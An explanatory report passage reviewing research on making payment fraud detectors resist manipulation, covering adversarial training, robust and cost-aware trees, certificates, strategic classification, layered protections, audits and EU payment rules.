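The data came from a payment processor and contained about 34 million online card transactions, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Melo and colleagues trained the detector on the first ten weeks, tuned it on the next four and tested it on the last six. The detector used gradient-boosted trees and started with about 250 features designed for a production system.

Each detector's score was its average recall as the false positive rate rose from 0 to 1%, the range in which a bank that can investigate few alerts has to work. The ordinary detector scored 0.42 and caught 58% of fraud at the 1% limit. Moderate attacks reduced its score by about 30%. The strongest reduced it to the level of random guessing, which would catch only about 1% of fraud at that limit. The adversarially trained detectors resisted the attacks much better.

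But without an attack, the detectors trained on simulated attacks scored 4% to 7% lower than the ordinary detector, or roughly 0.39 to 0.40. The bank would have to accept this lower score every day, whether or not fraudsters were manipulating their scores. A moderate attack lowers the ordinary detector's score by 30%. Even if the defence removed that whole effect, at least 13% of frauds would have to be manipulated before the benefit outweighed the 4% drop. For the strongest attacks, where the drop is 7%, the figure would be about 7%. Nobody has good data on what share of frauds are actually manipulated.

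The harm was also hard to predict. One configuration had lost only about 1% on the tuning data, so a bank that estimated the harm from data close to its training period might underestimate it.

Training for the strongest attack wasn't always best. The detector trained with a cost limit of 30 resisted small changes better than detectors also trained to expect new cards. The same training can't be ideal for every attack, so a bank has to decide which attacks are likely.

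This is better evidence for payments than most research on adversarial training, because the study used a large dataset and handled aggregated features carefully. It still has two weaknesses. The program altered each fraud separately, whereas a real fraudster could shape a whole series of payments on one card. In the example above, the other 1,100 might include earlier frauds that the same person would also have made smaller. The test attacks were new examples, but they used the same kinds of change and the same search method as the training attacks, so a fraudster with a different method might do better.

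Other results on financial data also suggest that training on simulated attacks helps. The artificial frauds that Paladini and colleagues used to counter poisoning reduced thefts for most detectors, and Zeng and colleagues found that adversarial training did best on the three FraudBench datasets with meaningful rules. But in both studies, the defender trained on attacks that closely resembled those in the test.

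### Attacks that weren't in the training data

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model faces a different attack from the one it was trained on. The study used 396,030 loans from Lending Club and let simulated applicants change only six features, including income, existing debt and the purpose of the loan. The attacks include the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes the features in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that reverses the decision. Salt-and-pepper noise replaces some values with the lowest or highest possible ones and swaps some categories.

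For each attack, they trained a model on a mix of 80% ordinary and 20% altered applications, then tested it against all four attacks. The table shows the neural network's ROC-AUC, which measures how well it ranked defaults above repaid loans.

| Training data | No attack | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.901 | 0.873 | 0.872 | 0.878 | 0.855 |
| With FGSM | 0.897 | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.891 | 0.852 |
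| With PGD | 0.895 | 0.954 | 0.959 | 0.895 | 0.854 |
| With DeepFool | 0.900 | 0.888 | 0.889 | 0.901 | 0.853 |
| With noise | 0.898 | 0.863 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| With all four | 0.899 | 0.912 | 0.915 | 0.898 | 0.867 |

Training on FGSM raised the ROC-AUC under FGSM from 0.873 to 0.952, but did nothing against noise. Training on noise made the network slightly worse against the other three attacks. The overall pattern was the same in a second lending dataset.

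The score of 0.952 under attack is suspiciously high, because the same network scored only 0.897 without one. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM moves the features by a fixed amount, here a tenth of their range, and the network learns to recognise that shift as a sign of default. It flagged 85% of the defaults with altered features but only 68% of those without, so a risky applicant would do better not to manipulate anything. Because applicants can always choose not to, the useful gain against FGSM is from 0.873 to at most 0.897.

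The failure against noise may also matter less than it seems, because noise made the ordinary network flag more applications as likely defaults, which is the opposite of what a dishonest applicant wants. DeepFool is a better test because it alters inputs specifically to change the model's classification. Training on FGSM raised the network's ROC-AUC against DeepFool from 0.878 to 0.891, and raised that of the transformer, another type of neural network in the study, from 0.856 to 0.894. Training on one attack therefore gave some resistance to another, but far less than to the attack used in training.

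Training on all four attacks gave the most balanced results. That makes it a sensible choice for a lender that doesn't know which attack to expect, but the results don't show how the model would handle an attack it wasn't trained on. Real applicants may also be unable to make the simulated changes. For instance, the attacks treated income and debt-to-income ratio as independent, although a change in income normally changes the ratio.

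*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested adversarial training on network intrusion detectors. The training cut the average success rate of attacks from 56% to 25%, but again the benefit varied by attack. The retrained detectors had a separate label for altered attacks, so they too were learning to recognise particular kinds of alteration.

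Training a detector on one attack can make it more vulnerable to another. Kantchelian and colleagues (2016) retrained tree ensembles on attacks that changed as few features as possible. The new ensembles resisted those attacks better, but *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that they became noticeably easier to fool with small changes spread over more features. Similarly, a payment fraud detector trained to catch thieves who switch cards might become more vulnerable to those who slightly adjust the amount, time and location.

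### Several models instead of one

Another approach is to make the attacker fool several models. In *Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors*, Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on different sets of features, favouring features that were informative and stable under small random changes. They added noise to the training data and used about a third of the models, chosen at random, for each decision. An attack that always fooled a single support vector machine fooled this ensemble 32% of the time, and accuracy without an attack rose from 94.2% to 96.5%.

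The randomness contributed little, since the success rate was only 36% without it. Replacing the careful choice of features mattered more, raising the rate to 51%. But the test used 600 artificial records with ten features and included no comparison with other robust models, so it provides very little evidence about fraud. FraudBench's ensemble, which used fraud data, performed very badly under attack on two of the four datasets.

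### Building trees for the worst case

A developer can also put the attacker into the training of each tree, without generating any altered frauds. An ordinary tree chooses the question that best separates fraud from honest payments. Chen and colleagues choose the one that still separates them best after an attacker has moved the data:

max over feature j and cut-off η of [ min over allowed changes of S(j, η) ]

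S measures how well the question separates the two classes. Suppose the question is whether the amount is above £200, and an attacker can change any amount by up to £20. Only payments between £180 and £220 can cross the cut-off. If many frauds are in that range, another cut-off or feature works better. Checking every combination of payments that might cross would take far too long, so Chen and colleagues check only a few cases.

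In an example with ten data points, the best question an ordinary decision tree can ask classifies 80% of them correctly, but every point is so close to the cut-off that an attacker can reduce accuracy to zero. A different question classifies only 70% correctly, but keeps that accuracy under every allowed change. Choosing questions by their accuracy under attack also works for boosted trees, and in tests on pictures of digits and clothing, the resulting trees took much larger changes to fool than ordinary ones.

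The basic method suits payments poorly because it lets every feature change by the same amount and lets honest examples change too. Later methods are more flexible. According to *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (2021), TREANT lets the developer describe the attacker with rules but trains slowly, while GROOT is faster and accepts a separate limit on how much each feature can change. A bank could then allow large changes to the amount and none to the age of the account. Aggregated features would still be a problem, because separate limits allow impossible combinations of count, total and mean. A new card would also change many of these features at once, by more than modest limits allow.

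### What a certificate covers

None of this training proves that a detector will resist an attack. A certificate does, for one particular input and a defined set of changes. A flagged fraud x has a certificate if:

f(x′) ≥ t for every x′ in A(x)

No attack that stays within A(x) can then lower this fraud's score below the threshold. Checking this exactly can take impractically long for large tree ensembles, so researchers often use simpler models or weaker guarantees.

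Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, use trees that ask only one question each. They consider what would happen if random noise changed the numerical features, and base the decision on what the model would say most often. If it would call a share p of the noisy copies fraud, with p above one half, the decision can't change as long as the attacker stays within a distance of:

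R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1, a share of 60% gives a radius of about 0.25, and 84% gives about 1. Other models need around 100,000 noisy copies to estimate p, and even then the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Horváth and colleagues can calculate p exactly for one-question trees, without sampling.

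The method also covers changes to categories, which matter a great deal in payments because a thief who uses a different device at a different type of shop changes two of them. On a credit dataset, the model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) was 74.1% without an attack. Its guaranteed balanced accuracy was 70.3% against numerical changes within a radius of 0.25, but this fell to 47.7% if the attacker could also change one category and to 26.0% with two. A model that rejected everybody would have a guaranteed balanced accuracy of 50%, so the guarantee is of little use once an attacker can change even one category.

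A certificate also doesn't cover frauds that the detector missed before any change, or changes outside A(x). It applies only to the model the researchers checked, so a bank that retrains its model every week needs new certificates each time. Horváth and colleagues warn that such guarantees could give users a false sense of security.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* found a large gap between how well intrusion detectors catch altered versions of known attacks and how well they catch new kinds of attack. A solver certified that, however the known attacks tested were altered within set limits, a random forest would still catch at least 99.8% of them and XGBoost practically all. The researchers then retrained both models with one family of attacks left out and tested them on that family at a false positive rate of 1%. Averaged over six families, the forest caught 76% of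 the attacks and XGBoost 40%. For password-guessing attacks, the figures were 57% and 4%. On a second dataset, the averages were 83% and 71%, still well below the near-perfect results on altered versions of known attacks.

The two models were almost equally robust to altered attacks, but one caught nearly twice as many new attacks as the other, a difference the certificates did not reflect. A bank could run the same test by leaving one type of fraud, such as account takeover, out of the training data and measuring how much of it the detector catches within the alert budget. This takes only one extra training run for each type of fraud.

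## Can manipulation be made unprofitable?

A bank can deter fraudsters by making manipulation unprofitable, even if manipulation remains possible. But a fraudster who loses one profitable method can switch to the next best, so the bank has to consider every option the fraudster has left. In experiments, mostly on spam, detectors that account for what each disguise costs the fraudster have made evasion more expensive, but they also tend to raise more false alarms.

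### The best remaining option

Suppose a fraudster can try to steal €1,000 with an ordinary, undisguised payment, which gets past the detector with probability 0.2. A decline costs the fraudster €50, mainly for a new stolen card. The expected profit is:

0.2 × €1,000 − 0.8 × €50 = €160

The fraudster could instead try for €300 and spend €20 on a disguise that raises the probability to 0.8:

0.8 × €300 − 0.2 × €50 − €20 = €210

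The disguise pays, so the bank hardens its detector against it and cuts the pass rate to 0.3:

0.3 × €300 − 0.7 × €50 − €20 = €35

Profit from the disguised fraud has fallen by €175 to €35. The fraudster will therefore go back to the undisguised €1,000 fraud, which makes them €160, so the defence has cost them only €50 per attempt. The expected theft falls from €240 to €200.

Most of the hardening also had no effect on this fraudster, because the disguise stops being the better option once its pass rate drops below about 66%, and the hardening lowered it to 30%. To make both frauds unprofitable, the bank would have to keep the pass rate below 20% for the disguised fraud and below about 5% for the undisguised one. It could also try to make declines more expensive for the fraudster, but each decline would have to cost €250 before the €1,000 fraud became unprofitable.

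Criminals' remaining options include other banks and other crimes. British scam losses rose recently while losses from unauthorised fraud fell slightly. This is what we'd expect if criminals were switching, but we can't tell from the totals whether they did.

### Anticipating the disguise

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated detection as a game in which both sides incur losses, and applied it to spam. The filter's owner loses something with every error, and blocking a genuine email is much worse than letting spam through. The spammer loses something with each change to a message and gains if the message gets through. The spammer therefore looks for the changes that would fool the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain.

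A defender who knows these costs can predict the disguise. An ordinary filter estimates how likely spam is to look like a given message x′ from past spam. Dalvi and colleagues' filter adds up all the original messages x that the spammer would turn into x′, plus x′ itself if the spammer would send it unaltered:

P(x′ | spam, after disguise) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x that ends up as x′

Suppose 1,000 honest payments and one fraud look like x′. An ordinary model would estimate the chance of fraud for such a payment at about 0.1%. If the bank predicts that thieves would disguise another 20 frauds to look like x′, the chance rises to 21 in 1,021, or about 2%. The bank might then investigate these payments, but it would have to check about 48 honest ones for every fraud.

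The spam results were much better than that example suggests. The data contained 481 spam messages and 2,412 genuine ones, and the simulated spammer could add up to 20 innocent-looking words to each message. The ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it. The new filter missed 93 and blocked no genuine messages. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the new one missed 164.

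However, the filter was given the spammer's exact costs, and the spammer assumed that nobody was expecting a disguise. When Dalvi and colleagues let the game continue for many rounds, the word-adding version never settled. The filter learned that the added words were signs of spam, so the spammer switched to others. The old words then stopped counting as signs of spam, and the spammer went back to them. A bank that retrains only on recent payments might see old disguises return in the same way.

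### Committing first

One way to avoid this cycle is to choose a model that will still work after people have responded to it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, set this up as a game between a "Jury", which publishes its model first, and a "Contestant", who then responds. The Contestant changes their features from x to whichever y gives the best result after costs:

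Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

Here f is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, and c is the cost of the change. The Jury sees only Δ(x), but it chooses the f that most often classifies the original x correctly.

Suppose an online shop trusts accounts that are at least 30 days old. A fraudster can buy an old account for €2 per day of age, and a successful fraud is worth €100. A 30-day account costs €60, which leaves a profit of €40. If the shop raises the limit to 50 days, the account costs €100 and the profit disappears. The shop could even publish the rule, because knowing it wouldn't make the fraud profitable. Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is a weak defence because outsiders can often work out a model from its decisions.

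They found an efficient way to get close to the best model when costs have a simple structure, as in this example, where the cost depends only on the difference in value between the two accounts. For general costs, even getting close to the best model is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that finding even a model that no small adjustment would improve can be impractical. Fraud costs may well be the difficult kind, since buying one new card changes many features at once.

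Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It did better than a standard classifier even when spammers manipulated their reviews only a little and the cost estimates were rough.

### What if the costs are wrong?

The theory assumes that the defender knows what each change costs. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) proved that for any error in the relative costs, there are data on which a linear model that would be perfect under the assumed costs does no better than chance under the real ones. This is a worst case, because they constructed the data to exploit the error. Hardt and colleagues' method held up in tests with inaccurate costs, and so did Li and colleagues' method in tests on spam and digits.

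Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing the model that does best under the worst plausible costs. Their analysis also supports a simple rule, which is that the score should depend less on features that are cheap to change. For a linear score with weights w_j, where changing feature j by one unit costs c_j and costs add up, a fraudster with budget B can lower the score by at most:

B × the largest value of |w_j| / c_j

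Suppose each fake positive review costs €0.50 and lowers a seller's fraud score by 0.005, while each day of account age costs €2 and lowers it by 0.002. A fraudster can lower the score by 0.2 by spending €20 on reviews, but only by 0.02 by spending the same amount on account age. The platform should therefore reduce the weight on reviews first.

A bank can also assume that changes cost fraudsters less than they probably do. Kireev and colleagues point out that a model that resists an attacker with low costs will also resist one with higher costs. But the bank may then defend against changes that no fraudster makes.

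### What if fraudsters don't calculate?

The theory also assumes that attackers choose whatever maximises their profit. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) instead considers attackers who fear losses more than they value gains, judge outcomes against their own expectations and misjudge small probabilities. It describes two ways the defence can fail, and both could happen to the shop that raised its limit to 50 days. If fraudsters never thought of buying old accounts, the shop has turned away honest customers for nothing (over-defence). If some overspend on 60-day accounts, they get through anyway (under-defence).

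Lv and colleagues base their model on research about ordinary people, and professional criminals may calculate more carefully. But most card fraudsters seem to ignore the cardholder's habits when they first use a stolen card, so I suspect a bank that plans for a perfect opponent will more often defend too much than too little. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) similarly finds that allowing for imperfect responses leads to less strict thresholds than the standard theory does.

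Fraudsters also don't know the model. Soon after Dalvi and colleagues' paper, Lowd and Meek called perfect knowledge of the model unrealistic in *Adversarial Learning*. But they showed how attackers could efficiently learn enough about a linear classifier to attack it. A fraudster who learns from past declines is responding to older versions of the model. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, a defender makes many times more mistakes when people respond to an average of past models instead of the current one.

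In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) show that hiding a model can sometimes increase its errors, an increase they call the "price of opacity". Their example is credit scoring, where applicants try to guess what the lender wants. Honest card customers rarely adjust their purchases to suit a fraud detector, so a bank probably has less to gain from openness. The result therefore doesn't mean that banks should publish their fraud models.

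### Trees that account for costs

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, built attackers' costs into the training of decision trees. The developer sets separate limits on how far an attacker can raise or lower each feature, based on whether the change has a negligible, low, medium or high cost. For example, a criminal can easily open a new account but has to wait or pay for an old one, so a bank could allow a large decrease in account age and only a small increase. The training program chooses the tree's questions to work best against the worst case within those limits. The robust trees in the previous section were trained with the same limit for every feature in both directions.

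The test used 25 features of links posted on Twitter, including spam links. The high-cost changes included hosting the spam pages on more of the expensive servers that tolerate criminal customers. The table shows the cost of evasion relative to that for ordinary trees. The percentages in the first column are the largest changes allowed in training, as a share of each feature's range. For the cost-based trees, these limits apply to changes of negligible cost, and more expensive changes had tighter limits.

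| Training | Cost of evasion | False positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.89% | 99.38% |
| Same limit for every feature (3%) | 8.0 | 5.49% | 96.59% |
| Same limit for every feature (10%) | 15.6 | 11.96% | 91.89% |
| Cost-based (up to 8%) | 9.9 | 2.05% | 98.24% |
| Cost-based (up to 12%) | 10.6 | 4.09% | 96.54% |
| Cost-based (up to 32%) | 3.4 | 9.62% | 93.85% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the 10.6-fold increase, but the 8% version looks like a better choice because it made evasion almost as expensive with half as many false alarms. Training the trees to withstand much larger changes made them worse in every way, so a bank can't assume that training against a stronger attacker is safer. Training with the same limit for every feature made evasion most expensive, but it flagged 12% of honest links.

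This test also measures costs in relative weights, not money. Evading the ordinary trees took the equivalent of changing one easily altered feature by 1% of its range. A 10.6-fold increase brings that to about 11%, which might still be trivial for a spammer. The experiment shows that cost-based limits can reduce false alarms, but it involved no payments, so it doesn't show that they make card fraud unprofitable.

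### Protecting the most valuable frauds

Kireev and colleagues tested cost-based defences on IEEE-CIS, a fraud dataset of online payments. They estimated that faking a different device type costs a fraudster $0.10, registering an email address at another domain costs $0.20, and buying a different type of card costs about $20. With a budget of $10, which covers the first two changes but not the third, their attack succeeded 45% of the time on average across three undefended models. With $30, which covers all three, it succeeded 57% of the time. Most of the successful attacks therefore needed changes costing no more than $0.30.

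One defence is to train the model to resist any disguise that costs the attacker no more than a fixed amount. On IEEE-CIS, this worked as long as the attacker spent no more than the bank had assumed. But training for a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that the bank would have done better without the three features. On home-loan data, the defence gave little protection against an attacker who looked for profitable applications, and with some settings it increased the attacker's profit.

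The other defence adjusts the budget to the value of the fraud. If a fraudster wants a profit of at least τ, the most they will spend on disguising a fraud x is:

budget(x) = max(0, value of x − τ)

With τ = $50, the model has to resist disguises costing up to $450 for a $500 fraud, but none for a $40 fraud. On the IEEE-CIS dataset, attackers could succeed against a model trained this way only by accepting less profit than the τ used in training. Against profit-seeking attackers, this defence consistently did better than fixed-budget defences with the same accuracy. It did about as well as they did against attackers with a fixed budget, so Kireev and colleagues recommend it when the bank doesn't know which kind of attacker to expect.

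This comes closer to making fraud unprofitable, but the bank has to choose τ, and a τ of $50 still allows profits below $50. A fraudster with many cards might accept $40 on each. The main experiments also fix the value of each fraud, so they leave out the choice between €1,000 and €300 in the example above. Kireev and colleagues report that letting the value vary made little difference.

### Stopping innocent-looking additions

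A bank can rule out one type of disguise completely by using a monotonic model. For chosen features, the score of such a model can never fall when the feature rises:

if x ≤ x′ in every feature, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

The attack on the spam filter worked because each innocent word lowered the score. With a monotonic filter that counts words, adding more of them can never lower the score. Malware researchers use the same idea because criminals can easily add harmless code to a program but can't remove the code that does the damage. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) explains that this protection needs both a monotonic model and features that the attacker can only increase.

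Many payment features don't meet the second condition. Suppose a thief has made two payments totalling €600 with a stolen card, then makes eight €1 payments to look more ordinary. The count rises from 2 to 10 and the total from €600 to €608, so a monotonic model that uses only these two features can't give the card a lower score. But the average payment falls from €300 to about €61, so a model that uses the average could give the card a lower score. Even the count and the total may fall if the thief waits, because older payments drop out of the 24-hour or seven-day window.

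In a monotonic model, the fraud score never falls as the amount rises, so a €310 payment can't score lower than an otherwise identical €290 one. A thief can still choose a smaller amount to lower the score, but stealing less reduces the profit.

A fully monotonic model can't use reassuring signals that a fraudster could add. For example, ten small purchases at the same café are good evidence that the real customer still has the card, but the model has to ignore them because a thief could make small purchases too. As a result, it may flag honest customers whom an ordinary model would have cleared.

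### Who pays for signals that are hard to fake?

A simpler option is to rely mostly on features that cost a lot to fake. Melo and colleagues' cost table suggests which ones these are, since it lists a completely different card as about 16 times as expensive as new network details. But leaving out features that are cheap to fake can reduce accuracy, as it did by seven percentage points for Kireev and colleagues' model on IEEE-CIS.

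The cost of faking a signal can also fall quickly. Typing rhythm was hard to imitate on a large scale until malware such as Herodotus added random delays. The cost of developing such software is spread over every fraud that uses it, so a €2,000 tool adds €20 per fraud if it is used 100 times, but only €2 if it is used 1,000 times. A bank that estimates the cost from the first few cases may therefore rely on the signal for too long.

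Some honest customers can't supply signals that are expensive to fake either. Students and recent immigrants often have short account histories, and people who share a phone may not have a device of their own. Someone whose phone and cards have just been stolen may have a new device and a new card, and so may look like a thief when they most need a payment to go through. If 2% of the online shop's honest orders come from accounts between 30 and 50 days old, the stricter age limit would affect about 20 of every 1,000 honest orders and might prevent only one fraud.

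Dalvi and colleagues' method makes this trade-off explicit, because the defender has to state how many times worse it is to block a genuine message than to miss spam. When the researchers raised this number from 10 to 1,000, their filter missed 164 of the 481 spam messages with added words, up from 93.

A bank can do the same calculation in money. In the example at the start of this section, hardening the detector saved €40 per attempted fraud. If one payment in 1,000 is an attempted fraud and each wrongly declined payment costs the bank €10 in phone calls and lost business, four extra false declines per 1,000 payments would cancel the saving. For comparison, the 8% version of Chen and colleagues' trees added nearly 12 false alarms per 1,000 honest links.

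## What protection can be built around the model?

A bank can limit the damage from a wrong score with protections that don't depend on the score, such as spending limits and delays. Each protection helps most when it catches frauds the model misses. It helps much less if the bank skips it when the score is low, as European rules currently allow for many online payments.

### When two layers miss the same frauds

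Suppose a model misses 20% of frauds, and a one-time passcode also fails to stop 20%. The share that gets past both is:

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(passcode misses | model misses)

If the model misses 20% of frauds and the passcode fails to stop 20%, then 4% get through both when the failures are independent. The share rises to 10% if the passcode fails against half of the frauds that the model misses. If the same frauds defeat both, the share is 20%, and the passcode adds no protection beyond the model's.

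A passcode complements the model well against a thief who has only a stolen card number, because the thief can shape a payment to fool the model but can't receive the passcode. Malware that controls the victim's phone may defeat both. In a scam, the real customer supplies the familiar device and the passcode. A second model trained on the same features adds little protection, because frauds designed to fool one model often fool another. A list of accounts that have already received stolen money would probably be more useful, since a fraudster can't get an account off the list by copying the victim's habits.

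The way a bank connects its layers matters too. If every customer has to enter the passcode and there is no other check, 20% of frauds get through. Suppose the bank instead asks for it only when the model flags a payment. The 20% of frauds that the model misses then go through unchallenged, along with a fifth of the 80% that it flags:

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%

Human review usually has the same weakness, because the score determines which payments people see. A JPMorganChase model found more fraudulent wire transfers at the same alert limit, without flagging more money in total, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Fraud Detection to the Dollar Test* (2026). That makes better use of investigators' time, but they still won't see fraudulent payments that score low.

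### Limits, delays and a second bank

A spending limit caps the loss whatever score the model gives each transaction. If a card has a limit of €500 a day and the bank takes a week to notice the fraud, the thief can take at most €3,500. European guidelines require payment providers to let customers adjust their limits, switch off some functions and receive alerts about attempted payments, according to RegAlert's *Consolidated version of EBA amending Guidelines on ICT and security risk management* (2026).

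A new EU law, the Payment Services Regulation, would delay some remote banking requests. The compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), requires a four-hour wait when someone remotely raises a spending limit or activates a banking app. Customers can opt out, but the opt-out also takes four hours, so a thief who takes over an account can't remove the protection immediately. The bank must notify the customer of the request at once, which gives them time to object. The delay helps less in a scam, where the customer makes the request and the criminal may be willing to wait.

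The new law would also require the recipient's bank to monitor payments before releasing the money. That bank can see the receiving account's history, which the sender's bank normally can't. Ten transfers from strangers to a new account would look suspicious to the recipient's bank, even if each one matched its sender's habits. It could return a suspicious payment, and would have to if the evidence was "clear and incontrovertible". A criminal who used somebody's long-established account might still get past both banks.

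A payment's speed limits what either bank can do. An ordinary transfer can take until the end of the next business day, which leaves time for a phone call. For an instant transfer, the sender's bank would have ten seconds to announce a refusal and wouldn't have to contact the customer first. Human review is hardly possible in that time, so the detector's score matters more.

### An exemption that depends on the score

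European law normally requires strong customer authentication (two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone) for online payments. The current rule, as quoted by the European Banking Authority (EBA), lets a provider skip this step for a remote payment that it has identified "as posing a low level of risk".

The provider's fraud rate determines how large an exempt payment can be. *PSD2 and EU Open Banking*, an online summary of the rules, lists fraud-rate limits of 0.13%, 0.06% and 0.01% for card payments of up to €100, €250 and €500, respectively. Providers calculate the rate on a rolling quarterly basis, according to Vixio's *EBA's Latest Q&As Offer Increased Clarity On PSD2 Implementation* (2024).

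The exemption has benefits. RSM UK, an accounting and consulting firm, points out that authenticating every payment frustrates customers and can reduce revenue. The limits also give providers a reason to keep fraud low. But a fraudster who lowers the score may now avoid both detection by the model and the passcode.

The fraud rate is a slow and imprecise check on this. It covers the value of all the provider's remote card payments, including those with strong authentication. Suppose a provider handles €100 million of these payments in a quarter and €40,000 is fraudulent, a rate of 0.04%. Payments exempt from authentication account for €20 million of the total and €5,000 of the fraud. If fraudsters then learned to exploit the exemption, fraud in exempt payments could rise fivefold to €25,000 before the overall rate reached the 0.06% limit. Late fraud reports would delay the warning further.

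A provider can reduce the risk by requiring authentication for a random share of exempt payments. If it challenges one in ten, a thief making 20 small payments with a stolen card has a 12% chance of avoiding a challenge every time. Some honest customers would have to enter a code for an ordinary purchase, but far fewer than without the exemption.

These rules are still in force, but their replacement is close. The Council adopted its position on the new regulation by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A parliamentary committee backed it on 1 December, and the final vote is due on 14 December (The Portugal Brief, *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back*, 2026). Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, so not before autumn 2028.

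The text agreed in the Council of the European Union still allows for a low-risk exemption but leaves the details to the European Banking Authority (EBA). The EBA would have a year to draft standards on which payments count as low-risk, which models providers may use and how they calculate fraud rates. It could ask providers to show that their scores resist manipulation, because a low fraud rate last quarter doesn't prove that they do.

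### Random audits

Investigators normally look mainly at payments with high scores, so the detector's scores largely determine what evidence they collect. A bank can correct this by also reviewing a random sample of payments with lower scores.

In this report's first example, the bank investigated 10,000 of its 1,000,000 payments. It missed 400 frauds before the manipulation and 1,200 after it. A random sample of 1,000 uninvestigated payments would contain 0.4 missed frauds on average before the manipulation and 1.2 after, a difference too small to notice. A sample of 50,000 would contain about 20 before and 61 after, but reviewing it would take five times the bank's alert budget.

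The bank can use fewer reviews if it samples some payments more heavily, such as those with large amounts or scores just below the threshold. It then has to correct for the uneven sampling. If payment i had a probability πᵢ of selection, the estimate is:

missed frauds ≈ Σ 1/πᵢ, over the frauds found in the sample

A fraud that had a one-in-100 chance of being selected for investigation counts as 100 frauds. Every payment needs some chance of selection, including the safest-looking ones, because fraudsters who use mimicry try to copy those. The investigator may also have to contact the customer, since a good imitation won't look suspicious in the data.

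In another kind of audit, the bank approves some payments that the model would have blocked. Otherwise, it rarely learns whether a declined payment was honest. If the bank in the example approved a random 1% of its 10,000 high-scoring payments and declined the rest, about 84 honest payments and 16 frauds would go through. At £150 each, the frauds would cost £2,400. The bank should make a new random choice for each payment rather than for each card, because a thief who found a card in the approved group could keep using it.

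### Monitoring and testing a replacement

Banks often check for drift by comparing the current distribution of scores with an earlier one. A common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the share of payments now in score band i, and eᵢ is the share in the earlier period. Analysts often treat a value above 0.1 as a warning.

This measure can miss a serious attack. In the same example, fraudsters moved 800 frauds from above the threshold to below it. With the threshold unchanged, the share of payments above it fell from 1% to 0.92%. With one band on each side of the threshold, the index is about 0.00007, even though missed frauds have tripled. A bank would do better to also watch the precision of its alerts, the results of its random audits and the number of fraud reports about low-scoring payments.

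When a detector gets worse, the bank can test a replacement with a champion-challenger comparison. The current model (the champion) makes the decisions, while the new one (the challenger) scores the same payments without affecting them. If the champion declines a payment that the challenger would have approved, the bank can't easily tell which model was right, because the payment never went through. The bank can learn some of these missing outcomes by approving a random sample of the payments that the champion would decline.

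The comparison can also overstate how well the challenger will perform once deployed. Fraudsters have adapted to the champion, so the challenger may catch frauds designed to evade only the champion. Part of the challenger's advantage could disappear within weeks after it replaces the champion.

### Patching a detector with written rules

Retraining takes time and can make a detector worse, so banks also add rules by hand. In *Patching the Blind Spots*, a study of fraud detection at eBay, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to write such rules and left the detector unchanged.

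They gave three language models a summary of the detector's trees and of how much each feature raised the scores of known frauds. They asked the models to think like a fraudster who knows which features the detector uses, and to propose rules based mainly on features that it underweights. One rule flagged repeated failed payments to the same address over 14 days in certain groups of buyers, which could indicate card testing. In the calibration data, fraud was 71.6 times as common as average among the 6,249 payments that matched this rule.

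Qu and colleagues discarded rules that didn't find more fraud than average. For each remaining rule, they calculated its lift, which is how much more common fraud is when the rule matches, compared with payments that have similar scores. They then converted the original score to a percentile p and adjusted it:

new odds = p / (1 − p) × the lift of every matching rule

For example, a payment at the 98th percentile has odds of 49. If it matches one rule with a lift of 3, its odds triple to 147, which corresponds to the 99.3rd percentile. The system averages the results from many sets of rules and converts them back to the original scale, so the old threshold still works. Switching off the rules restores the original scores.

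Qu and colleagues first tested this on an experimental detector trained on payments from October and November 2025. The test payments, from January to early March 2026, came from a control group that eBay approves regardless of score. The table gives the change from the original detector in percentage points, averaged over six thresholds.

| Change to the detector | Recall at equal precision | Precision at equal recall |
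|---|---|---|
| Added rules | +2.3 | +1.6 |
| One extra round of training | −7.7 | −2.9 |
| 100 extra rounds of training | −46.4 | −34.8 |
| Full retraining | −46.4 | −41.7 |

The two figures of −46.4 mean that the model never reached the original detector's precision, so Qu and colleagues counted its recall as zero. They blame bias in the training data, which contained only approved payments. Bias may not be the whole explanation, since the December data used to adapt the detector appear to have come from the control group too. Overfitting to a small sample could also have contributed.

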